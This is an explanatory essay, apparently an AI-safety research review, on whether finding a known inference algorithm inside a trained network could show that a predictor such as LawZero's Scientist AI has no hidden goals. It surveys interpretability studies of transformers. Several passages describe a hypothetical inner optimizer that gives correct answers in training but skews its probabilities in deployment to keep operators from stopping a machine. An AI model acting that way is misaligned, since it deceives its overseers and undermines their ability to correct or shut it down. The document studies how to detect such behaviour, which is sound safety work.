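# Finding a Known Inference Algorithm Inside a Neural Network as Evidence That It Has No Goals

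## What is the proposal, and what would it show?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which engineers adjust during training until the outputs score well on a chosen measure. This training doesn't determine the internal steps that produce the outputs, so two networks with the same score may work quite differently. Some AI safety researchers worry that the steps inside a powerful system could include pursuing a goal that nobody chose. One response is to build systems that only predict, taking a question and returning a probability. Whoever trains such a system then needs evidence that it does nothing else.

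Statistics may provide that evidence. Inference algorithms are explicit procedures for working out how probable something is given some observations, and statisticians fully understand many of them. If researchers could show that a trained network computes its answers by the steps of one of these algorithms and by no other route, they would have a reason to believe that the network pursues no goal, provided that none of those steps involves pursuing one. An identification is the claim that a network computes its outputs by the steps of a named algorithm. Researchers look for evidence for identifications through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) to find out what procedure they carry out.

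### The Predictor and the worry about it

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system called the Scientist AI that is meant to be safe because it only makes predictions. Its core is the Predictor, an inference network, meaning a network trained to output probabilities that approximate a Bayesian posterior.

A posterior is the probability of a claim after updating its starting probability, the prior, on evidence. Suppose a machine has a fault with prior probability 0.5, and a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the fault is present and 0.2 if it is absent. The probability of a fault and a positive test is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of no fault and a positive test is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. These are the only two ways to get a positive test, so the posterior probability of a fault after a positive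 test is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the Predictor as a function that takes a context x and a statement y about almost anything, written in natural language, mathematics or code. It returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior Pₙ(y | x), which combines a prior over causal models of the world with a fixed dataset of n observations. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions. It can answer in one pass or average over intermediate statements proposed by a second learned model, the Explainer.

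Most of the dataset would come from ordinary text, and LawZero would attach a source to nearly every sentence in a step called contextualization. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", rather than presenting the claim as a fact. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements would enter as plain facts. Training then pushes the Predictor to explain why people write what they write and to assign probabilities to whether their claims are true. This is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization only as a list of requirements, their accuracy results hold in the limit of growing data and computation, and the paper contains no experiments on a trained Predictor.

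The proposal addresses what LawZero calls implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour in a trained system that its designers never specified. In *Goals Without Authors*, LawZero contrasts it with explicit agency, where engineers wrap a model in a visible loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done. LawZero attributes implicit agency to both stages of ordinary language-model training. Pre-training on human text teaches a model to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour achieves goals. The Predictor's training is meant to avoid both.

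That still leaves a worry that Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out before the Scientist AI was proposed, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training keeps whatever weights score well, and a network can score well by running its own optimization, comparing candidate outputs against an internal objective and emitting the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer; a plainer name is "inner optimizer". Training might produce one unintentionally, and its objective might differ from the one in the training code. They describe their work as speculative. They say that if inner optimizers hardly ever arise, there is nothing to fix, and that if some method can prevent them, building systems without them may be better than trying to align the ones that appear.

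In the fault example, a Predictor containing an inner optimizer could answer 0.82 in every training case but 0.30 in deployment whenever a higher figure would lead the operators to stop the machine. Its training loss would be perfect, so nobody who looked only at the training results would notice that its answers depend on their effects.

### What "has no goals" means

LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three components: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Intelligence is the capacity to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal, and to favour behaviour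 that brings the preferred outcome about. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the usual log-likelihood loss is not goal-directed, but one whose designers give one class double weight has a preference.

The Scientist AI is supposed to combine high intelligence with narrow affordances and very little goal-directedness. So the claim that a network "has no goals" concerns only its goal-directedness. The network may still be capable, and someone could still use it to pursue a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise say that a language model trained only to model a body of text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, but that deployment scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make it goal-directed.

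Bengio and colleagues formalise the idea of symmetry as a property called consequence-invariance. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when future events are relabelled, and the questions with them, in any way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The exact posterior Pₙ has this property because the dataset lies in the past and the relabelling does not change the prior. A function that answers 0.5 to every question also has it, so a Predictor can be consequence-invariant without being accurate.

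A real network would almost certainly lack this property at the start of training, because random errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that no part of the training process reward, rank or select a Predictor for the downstream effects of its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and, less obviously, choosing between saved versions of the network by their errors after deployment. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, as long as training scores the forecasts only against the posterior.

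### Why LawZero expects dangerous Predictors to be rare

LawZero announced the safety argument on 2 July 2026 and described it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The argument starts from a harmful event H chosen by the designers, such as people losing the ability to inspect or shut down the system. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that H happens to the probability that it does not). If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind this guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, measured under Pₙ.

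The argument covers only harms that one mistake could not cause. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate risk many times, in a consistent direction. For example, a Predictor might guard a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm would take something like 100 wrongly approved turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio (2025) had made the same point using Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Perhaps one move in a hundred is good and a game lasts about a hundred moves, so random play finds a winning line with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. He suggested using the logarithm of such a probability as a score for agency, on which the laws of physics would score zero.

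The theorem itself sorts all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups whose training loss is nearly equal. It then bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when engineers draw networks at random, as they do at the start of training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. So after training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad times R_shell, and averaging over the bands gives the same bound for the overall share.

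The argument therefore depends on R_shell and C_bad both being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because Predictors can deviate from the posterior in an enormous number of directions, and only a few combinations of deviations support any one harmful plan. They argue that C_bad is small because of consequence-invariance. Training provides no signal that points towards H, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations between danger and what an optimizer responds to, such as gradients.

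The argument for C_bad seems stronger than the one for R_shell, because removing a reward for outcomes removes the most obvious route to steering. The argument for R_shell is weaker than the chatbot figure suggests, because the figure treats the errors as independent, while a single objective in an inner optimizer could produce all ten thousand of them together. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. They also concede that the sparsity can collapse if harmful deviations line up with the directions in which networks of equal loss are most plentiful. Whether a simple inner objective lies in such a direction is an open empirical question. Sampling freshly initialized networks will not settle it, because they almost never have the low loss of the bands that matter.

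Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. After replying to the objection that a model's answers may not reflect its internal beliefs, they say the remaining concern is an inner optimizer in the Predictor's weights that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the outputs that matter for safety. They answer that such an optimizer must either show up in the explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare according to the theorem. They also say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Experimenters could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow loss band, but "positive certification remains harder", since it needs structural arguments or calibrated sampling.

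Finding a known inference algorithm in a network would supply a structural argument about the particular network that training produced, whereas the theorem concerns all the networks that training might produce.

Some published criticism would still apply even after a perfect identification. The online commentary *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* addresses an earlier theorem from Bengio's group, which holds only if the true theory of the world is among the system's hypotheses. The commentator argues that checking this condition amounts to checking that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. The 2026 theorem avoids that form of the objection because it measures harm under Pₙ, without reference to the true theory. But its condition on C_bad is open to a similar objection, since it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that training had not favoured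 dangerous Predictors without an independent way to recognise them. An identification could help with that. It would not answer the commentator's other point, that no property of the trained network prevents someone from adding a scaffold that gives it goals.

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the system's answers could be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, for example, it might return a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The post's author also doubts that a system can learn causes without acting on the world. A commenter replied that modest assumptions, such as that causes generally precede effects, already help to some extent. Bengio himself accepts that a predictor can easily be used to choose actions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 16 April 2026, he said that asking an honest predictor which actions would achieve a goal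 is enough to produce a policy, and that LawZero intends to build a safe agent this way.

### Two ways to compute a posterior

The fault example takes one line of arithmetic, but with a few hundred interacting variables, the same sum would run over more combinations than any computer could list. Inference algorithms are designed to avoid listing them all.

Belief propagation, also called message passing, works on a factor graph, a diagram that represents a probability distribution as variables joined by factors. Each factor is a table of non-negative weights. Multiplying all the factors together and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the distribution. The fault example has two variables, Fault and Test, and three factors. The prior factor involves only Fault and has weights (0.5, 0.5). The test factor joins Fault to Test, and its weights for positive and negative results are 0.9 and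 0.1 if there is a fault, and 0.2 and 0.8 if there isn't. The observation factor involves only Test and has weights (1, 0) because the result was positive.

The algorithm sends messages along the lines of the diagram. A message is a list of numbers, one for each value of the variable on that line. Each variable sends a factor the product of the messages from its other factors. To send a message to a variable, a factor multiplies its table by the messages from its other variables and sums over those variables. In the example, the observation factor sends (1, 0) to Test, which forwards it to the test factor. That factor sums over Test and sends (0.9, 0.2) to Fault, while the prior factor sends Fault (0.5, 0.5). The product of these two messages is (0.45, 0.10), which rescales to 0.82 and 0.18. A second, independent positive test would add another message of (0.9, 0.2) and raise the probability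 of a fault to 0.95.

The messages are local summaries, but the result is exact whenever the graph is a tree (a graph with no loops). If the graph has loops, the same evidence can travel around a loop and be counted more than once, so the result is generally only approximate.

Importance weighting estimates an average under one distribution by sampling from another and reweighting the samples. Write p̃(z) for the unscaled probability of a hidden state z together with the evidence, q(z) for the proposal, the distribution that supplies the samples, and h(z) for the quantity whose average is wanted. The algorithm draws z₁, …, z_K from q and computes the self-normalised estimate:

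estimate = Σₖ wₖ h(zₖ) / Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = p̃(zₖ) / q(zₖ)

Because we divide by the sum of the weights, we don't need to know the overall scale of p̃, which is usually hard to compute. In the fault example, h is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, and p̃ is 0.45 or 0.10. A proposal distribution that samples "fault" half the time gives each fault sample a weight of 0.9 and each other sample a weight of 0.2. With 500 samples of each kind, the estimate is 450 / (450 + 100), or about 0.82, as before.

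A lopsided proposal reaches the same answer, given enough samples. If q guesses "fault" only a tenth of the time, each fault sample gets a weight of 4.5 and each other sample a weight of about 0.11, so 100 fault samples and 900 others again give 0.82. With only ten samples from this proposal, there is a 35% chance that none is a fault, and the estimate is then zero. The formula corrects for the proposal completely only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and only if the proposal gives nonzero probability to every state that p̃ does.

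### From looking for goals to explaining the whole computation

The more familiar way to check a network for hidden goals is to look for them, by probing the activations for signs of deception or planning or by trying inputs that might provoke misbehaviour. A positive finding is informative, but the value of a negative one depends on whether the researchers knew what a goal would look like in the weights and had tools that could detect it. A goal may take a form that nobody has thought to look for.

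Identification reverses the burden. Researchers name an algorithm, show that it accounts for the network's outputs, and conclude that there is no inner optimizer because there is no room for one. They need no description of what a bad computation looks like. In exchange they need a nearly complete account of the network, and so far nobody has one for any large language model. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

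1. The network follows algorithm A.
2. A, with the parameters found in the network, does not choose outputs for their effects.
3. Nothing else in the network affects the output.

If all three premises are true, the network does not choose its outputs for their effects, which is what having no goals means here. Evidence for one premise may do little to support the others, so the following sections test them in turn.

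Premise 1 is about the steps the network carries out, so matching outputs cannot establish it. A lookup table that stored 0.82 next to "positive" would agree with belief propagation on the fault example without running it. A researcher who claims that the network passes messages should be able to point to an internal value that serves as the message (0.9, 0.2). The researcher can then test the claim with an interchange intervention, which means copying an internal value from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The message for a negative test is (0.1, 0.8). Copying the value that serves as this message into the run with a positive test should lower the answer from 0.82 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11.

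Premise 2 includes the words "with the parameters found" because identifying a network's algorithm doesn't reveal the numbers it uses. Belief propagation specifies how to combine messages but not the values in the tables. A network could combine messages correctly but have 0.5 in its test factor where it should have 0.9, and it would then report 0.71 after a positive test, which would be an ordinary error. But if the entry dropped to 0.5 only in contexts where a high answer would lead the operators to stop the machine, the network would still be running belief propagation while its answers steered the operators. Premise 2 therefore requires researchers to read the learned numbers as well as the procedure, and to say what those numbers depend on.

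Premise 3 concerns the residual, the part of the network's computation or behaviour that the explanation leaves out. Even in a network that passes messages on the fault graph, a few extra weights could change the final answer on one input in a million. Tests of premise 1 on typical inputs would succeed and the tables would all be correct, because the change would not be part of the algorithm. This could be the form taken by an inner optimizer of the kind that Bengio and colleagues leave open, one that is coherent nearly everywhere but wrong where safety depends on it.

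## Which inference algorithms have been found inside trained networks?

Several research groups have tried to establish something like premise 1 for small networks. They train a network on data from an artificial process simple enough that they can calculate the exact posterior, then test whether the network arrives at the same posterior by a procedure they can identify. Their goal was to understand how networks compute rather than to certify that a network has no goals, so their results bear only indirectly on the safety argument.

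The evidence for these findings varies in strength. Matching outputs are weak evidence on data like the training data and stronger evidence on unfamiliar data. Researchers can also train a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from the network's activations, to check whether the algorithm's intermediate values are there. Stronger evidence comes from changing those values and seeing whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Sometimes researchers can also derive from the algorithm what weights the network should have and compare them with the trained weights.

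Nearly all these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, symbols or numbers) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers update these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each position receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it has access to, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. In the feed-forward step, the network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. A layer may have several attention heads, each computing its own weighted average.

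### Belief propagation on a tree

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) studies two tasks that belief propagation solves exactly. The data come from a tree. A root symbol, one of four possibilities, is turned into a pair of child symbols according to a fixed table of probabilities, and the same table turns each child into another pair. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which form the network's input sequence. The network must either name the root or fill in one masked symbol of the sequence. Belief propagation finds the root by passing messages up the tree from the 16 symbols, and finds the masked symbol by passing them up and then back down to the masked position.

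The transformers had four layers with one attention head each, vectors of 128 numbers, and about 2.3 million parameters. With enough training sequences, they predicted the root correctly every time, and their probabilities for a masked symbol closely matched those from belief propagation.

The more telling test relies on what Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the filtering parameter, k. At k = 0 the process is the full tree. At higher k, it skips the first k rounds of branching, generates each of the 2ᵏ symbols at level k independently from the root, and then lets the tree branch as usual below them. Given the root, each of those symbols keeps the probability it would have had in the full tree, so filtering removes only the correlations between them. With k = 2, for example, the sequence consists of four blocks of four symbols, and the blocks are independent given the root. With k = 4, all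 16 symbols are independent given the root, and exact inference multiplies 16 pieces of evidence together. Each value of k has its own correct version of belief propagation, BPₖ.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers on data with one value of k and tested them on data with another. BPₖ with the training value of k is less accurate on the test data than it could be, because it assumes a process that didn't generate that data. The transformers matched its accuracy, including the loss caused by this mismatch. This is much better evidence than a match on familiar data, where every sufficiently good method approaches the exact posterior because that is the best possible answer. On mismatched data, the answer from BPₖ differs from the best one, and training didn't reward the network for reproducing the mistakes of BPₖ. A network that relied on an unrelated shortcut would probably have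 failed in other ways.

Even so, the test identifies which probability model the network's answers fit, but not the steps that produce them. Any exact method for that model, including a brute-force sum over all the hidden symbols in the tree, would make the same mistakes. The network's probabilities also matched those from belief propagation less closely when Garnier-Brun and colleagues fed in sequences of uniformly random symbols, though the two still correlated strongly.

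The way the network's answers changed during training supports the same conclusion as the mismatch test. Early on, they were closest to BP₄, which uses only the link between each symbol and the root. They then moved towards BP₃ and so on down to BP₀, as the network learned correlations over longer and longer distances.

The evidence about what happens inside the networks is more limited. In networks trained to fill in masked symbols, the average attention weights formed blocks. Early layers mixed neighbouring symbols and later layers mixed larger groups, in the same order that messages move up the tree. When the training data were filtered, the blocks were roughly the size of the groups that remained correlated. Probe results were consistent with this. From the vector at a single position, probes could recover that position's ancestors up to about the level that the layer should have reached,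 and they did worse on higher ancestors.

Belief propagation for a masked symbol takes eight steps, four up and four down, but the network has only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed that four layers can be enough by writing out weights by hand for a four-layer transformer that reaches the same result by a different recursion. It avoids the downward pass by storing 16 extra numbers at each position.

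They state that this construction is not an exact explanation of the trained network. It is a plausible implementation because its attention pattern is compatible with the one that training produced, but other weights could produce similar blocks. Three-layer networks also predicted the root about as well as four-layer ones, so good answers don't require one layer per level of the tree. The evidence doesn't include an intervention on the values that would serve as messages.

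### Belief updates along a chain

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between states an observer cannot see and emits a visible token at each step. Its factor graph is a chain, which is a simple tree, so belief propagation is exact here too. A single message passed forward along the chain is enough to predict the next token.

One such model, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the favourite token of its current state with probability α, or one of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2 each. Write bᵢ for the probability that the process is in state i, given the tokens so far. When a new token arrives, Bayes' rule gives:

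new bⱼ = eⱼ × Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ, rescaled so that the three values add up to one

Here Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and eⱼ is the probability that state j emits the observed token. The three probabilities form a belief state, which is a posterior over the hidden states. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the points for all possible token sequences form a fractal.

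Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this pattern in a transformer trained only to predict the next Mess3 token. They used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream to the exact belief state for each input, and the mapped points formed the fractal. Regression from 64 dimensions could produce a shape that isn't in the data, so they ran controls. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

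A second process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or, and it has 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues found all 36 by combining the activations of every layer, although not in the last layer alone. Several of these states lead to the same next-token prediction, so a network trained on next-token prediction might have been expected to merge them. Distances between the exact belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-token predictions explained only 31%.

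These results show that a probe can read the posterior out of the activations. They don't show how the network computes the posterior or whether its output depends on it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors does the computation.

The textbook update is a poor fit for such a network. Each new belief state depends on the previous one, so the calculation has to run through the tokens in order, whereas an attention head handles all the earlier tokens at once and can only add up contributions from them. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what the best sum of separate contributions would be. For Mess3 their answer comes to:

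b = π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ × (b(zₙ) − π)

In this formula π is the belief state before any token (one third for each state), zₙ is the token n places back, and b(zₙ) is the belief state an observer would hold after seeing only that token. Each token contributes a correction that doesn't depend on the other tokens. The factor (1 − 3x)ⁿ shrinks corrections from older tokens, since the hidden state has had more time to change.

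Suppose x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, values that Piotrowski and colleagues used. One token "0", which state 1 emits most often, raises the probability of that state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. After a second "0", the formula gives 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.55 × 0.27, or about 0.75, and Bayes' rule gives 0.73. After a third, the formula gives 0.83 and Bayes' rule 0.79. The formula overshoots because the size of each token's correction doesn't depend on the tokens before it. If the process changed state less often (x = 0.05), the formula would give state 1 a value of 1.76 after ten tokens of "0", which is too large to be a probability.

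The trained network closely followed this formula. Attention to a token fell off as (1 − 3x)ⁿ with its distance n, and hardly depended on which token it was. As the formula also implied, the vectors that attention moves between positions pointed in the same direction whenever the token was the same, and were shorter where the attention weights were larger. When x exceeds one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. A single attention head can't do this because its weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would need a second head. They found that one-head networks learned a distorted pattern and made worse predictions, while two-head networks learned the right pattern.

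A theory of a network's task is unlikely to predict the network's contents by accident, and this is the most detailed evidence of that kind among these cases. However, the formula matches the network's activations closely only when α is between 0.2 and 0.6. The predicted embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start) also have the wrong sign in the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't know why. More importantly, the formula describes only the attention step. The feed-forward step then bends the overshooting sums into something close to the exact belief states. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this effect as a continuous warping and leave the exact function to future work, so they have identified an algorithm, one that was in no textbook, for only half of a one-layer network.

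A search limited to known algorithms could have missed this one, which matters to anyone who hopes to certify a network this way. The network combines evidence differently from Bayes' rule, and researchers recognised the difference as systematic only after calculating what attention can and cannot do.

### Gradient descent on examples in the input

Transformers can also learn from worked examples in their input and handle a new case without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) gives weights that make one simplified attention layer fit a linear model to the examples by one step of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. Transformers trained on linear regression problems behaved much like this construction. *What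 Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) also found that trained transformers matched standard regression methods, but the best-fitting method changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data.

In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen and colleagues (2023) disputed the wider claim. They pointed out that the supporting studies used hand-built weights or trained networks directly on streams of regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. In their tests on a pretrained language model, in-context learning and gradient descent also differed, for example in how much the order of the examples mattered.

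The two sides tested different networks, so both may be right. Small transformers trained on regression may approximate gradient descent while language models do something else. But given the objection, we can learn little about a large network from finding an algorithm in a toy one, unless someone repeats the work on the large network.

Finding gradient descent inside a network would also complicate the argument that the network has no goals. Gradient descent is an optimization procedure, so a network that runs it on its input contains something close to what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, even if its objective is only to fit the examples.

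### Small transformers against exact posteriors

Output matching has become much more precise since 2024. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, where the exact posterior is known at every position and there are far too many possible problems for a network to memorise. They mainly compare the entropy of the network's predictions, which is their uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), with the entropy of the exact posterior.

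In one task, a hidden rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network receives the pairs one at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the exact entropy, on average, over 2,000 unseen rules. The exact posterior in this task spreads probability evenly over the outputs that haven't yet appeared, so a network could match it by ruling out used outputs. This is correct Bayesian reasoning here, but it would not help with most other problems.

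In the second task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five tokens, whose probabilities are given at the start of the sequence. The network has to carry out the forward calculation with numbers it has only just received, which makes a good result harder to explain without that calculation. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters came within 0.000075 bits of the exact entropy on 20-step sequences, the length it was trained on. Beyond that length, the error rose smoothly to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the network learned one repeated step rather than a calculation tied to 20-step sequences. Since different distributions can have the same entropy, they also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely.

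A match on familiar data can be misleading, as a variant of this network shows. Agarwal and colleagues switched off attention in the top two layers and trained the network on the same task. Its error at 20 steps was 0.00157 bits, which many researchers would accept as a match. At 50 steps the error was 1.79 bits, while the most uncertain prediction possible over five tokens has an entropy of 2.32 bits. The training setup also matters a great deal. The same paper used another transformer, with about 2.7 million parameters, to compare architectures. Its error on this task was 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the best one.

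That comparison also included Mamba, which carries a running summary through the sequence instead of using attention. Mamba was off by only 0.024 bits on the hidden Markov task, so two networks with different architectures both came close to the same posterior. A simple feed-forward network of matching size was off by about 0.4 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the transformers as working in stages. The first layer sets up nearly perpendicular directions for the different hypotheses, the middle layers narrow attention to those that remain possible, and the last layers refine the probabilities. Removing any one layer from the network trained on the pairing task multiplied its error more than tenfold. A follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), reports that attention weights in these small networks match the exact posteriors to within a divergence of about 0.05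 bits. These measurements show that the layers matter and that the activations are orderly, but they do not give an algorithm that someone could run in place of the network. Agarwal and colleagues say that their claim of Bayesian inference concerns the function from inputs to outputs.

A smaller study examines the internals in more detail. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on sequences of three tokens. Each sequence records a "parent" with the value plus or minus, and two "children" that each copy the parent's value with a fixed probability p. There are three families, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own tokens. The tokens arrive in random order, and the network predicts the next one.

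When both children come first, the network has to infer the parent from them, as in the fault example with two tests. If p is 0.8, one child with the value plus makes the odds on a plus parent 4 to 1, and two such children make them 16 to 1, which doubles the log odds. Mohammadpour and Franke trained each network to name the parent after both children for only two of the three families, to test whether it would apply the rule it learned from them to the third.

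The network adds up log-odds approximately. The attention step averages the vectors of the two children. One component of the average, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the belief coordinate, indicates which parent value the evidence favours. It takes only three values, for plus, minus and undecided, and it is the same for one plus child as for two. The counting happens afterwards, in a step called normalization, which divides the whole vector by its spread before the network produces its output. Averaging two tokens cancels much of the rest of the vector, so the spread is smaller with two children than with one, and dividing by a smaller number makes the belief coordinate larger. Searching the weights for an addition would not reveal this mechanism.

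Mohammadpour and Franke then added set amounts to the belief coordinate and recorded how the predictions for the parent and for the unseen sibling changed. By Bayes' rule, if the parent is plus with probability P, the sibling is plus with probability pP + (1 − p)(1 − P). At p = 0.8, moving P to 0.8 should move the sibling to 0.68. The two predictions moved together as the rule requires over the whole range tested. This is close to an interchange intervention, except that Mohammadpour and Franke calculated the amounts they added. It is also the only test among these cases that changes a network's internal estimate of a hidden cause and checks two separate consequences of the change.

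The family with the missing training cases did worse. The spread shrank by only 67% as much as in the others, so two agreeing children yielded less than twice the evidence of one, and the error on those cases was about ten times the average over all positions. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute the shortfall to many small misalignments between the network's components, which their analysis could not separate. Even a network of 4,051 parameters therefore departs from the algorithm, and it does so on inputs that training did not cover, where a safety argument would depend most on the algorithm holding.

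### Networks that predict from tables

The networks described so far were built for study, but TabPFN is in practical use, and it has more in common with LawZero's Predictor than a toy transformer does. It is a family of transformers trained on a vast number of synthetic datasets, each generated from a random causal model. Given a table with some labelled rows, it predicts the labels of other rows in a single pass. Its training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior over the kinds of dataset it saw, so it is an inference network in the sense defined earlier.

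Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, trained probes on TabPFN version 2. When the label in a table was a × b + c, a linear probe could recover the product a × b from the middle layers, but the signal faded in later ones. The final answer was readable from about layer 5, two or three layers before the network's own output step could have decoded it. Probes also recovered the coefficients of a linear rule, but only within a single large table. A probe trained across separate tables failed, which suggests that TabPFN encodes the same coefficient differently from table to table. The probe that worked may have been distinguishing the particular rules in its table without reading the coefficients.

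In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) intervened on version 2.5, which has 18 layers and vectors of 192 numbers. They disabled the attention heads that mix information between columns, one at a time, and copied values from normal runs into runs with altered inputs. On the a × b + c task, one head mattered about five times as much as any other, and its effect peaked in the first layer. On a harder task with 50 columns, the same head had an effect of similar size, but it peaked near the end of the network, in layer 16. The researchers say that two synthetic datasets cannot establish a general pattern. They also found that copying a whole layer's state from a normal run restored the normal prediction almost completely, at every depth, but this would happen in any layered network, because everything after a layer depends only on that layer's state.

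So researchers can locate some of TabPFN's computation and name a few of the intermediate quantities, but neither study identifies an inference algorithm. Premise 1 does not yet have a candidate for algorithm A in TabPFN, the trained network closest in purpose to the Predictor.

### Importance weighting

None of these studies identifies importance weighting in a trained network, though attention heads resemble it in a way that could mislead. An attention head turns a score for each position into a positive weight, then takes the weighted average of the positions' vectors. The self-normalised estimate from importance weighting is also a weighted average, taken over samples instead of positions. Anyone could therefore describe any attention head as weighting samples by importance.

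Describing an attention head as importance weighting is informative only if the description could turn out false. To test it, researchers would have to say what hidden state each position represents and what proposal supplied it, then show that the head's weights equal p̃(z)/q(z) up to a common factor. They could also change the proposal, for instance by presenting some hypotheses twice as often in the input, and check that the weights on those hypotheses halve relative to the others. Importance weighting requires this change, and a network that merely attends to similar tokens would probably not show it.

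| Study | Task | Network | Algorithm claimed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | Infer the root or a masked symbol of a four-level tree | Four layers, about 2.3 million parameters | Belief propagation | Outputs on familiar and mismatched data; attention maps; probing |
| Shai and colleagues | Predict tokens from a hidden Markov model | Vectors of 64 numbers | Bayesian belief updating, with no account of the steps | Probing |
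| Piotrowski and colleagues | Predict tokens from Mess3 | One layer, vectors of 64 numbers | A sum of separate corrections, weighted by (1 − 3x)ⁿ | Prediction of attention weights, vectors and number of heads |
| Von Oswald and colleagues; Akyürek and colleagues | Linear regression from examples in the input | Small transformers | Gradient descent or other regression methods | Outputs; comparison with hand-built weights |
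| Agarwal and colleagues | Hidden pairings; new hidden Markov models | About 2.7 million parameters | Exact Bayesian inference, as a function from inputs to outputs | Outputs on unseen problems and longer sequences; removal of layers and heads; probing |
| Mohammadpour and Franke | Infer a hidden common cause | 4,051 parameters | Adding up evidence by Bayes' rule, approximately | Outputs on held-out cases; analysis of activations; intervention |
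| Gupta, Sethi and Kumar | Predict labels in a table | TabPFN version 2 | None | Probing |
| Gupta, Kumar and colleagues | Predict labels in a table | TabPFN version 2.5, 18 layers | None | Intervention |

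## How can a real match be told from a description that fits any network?

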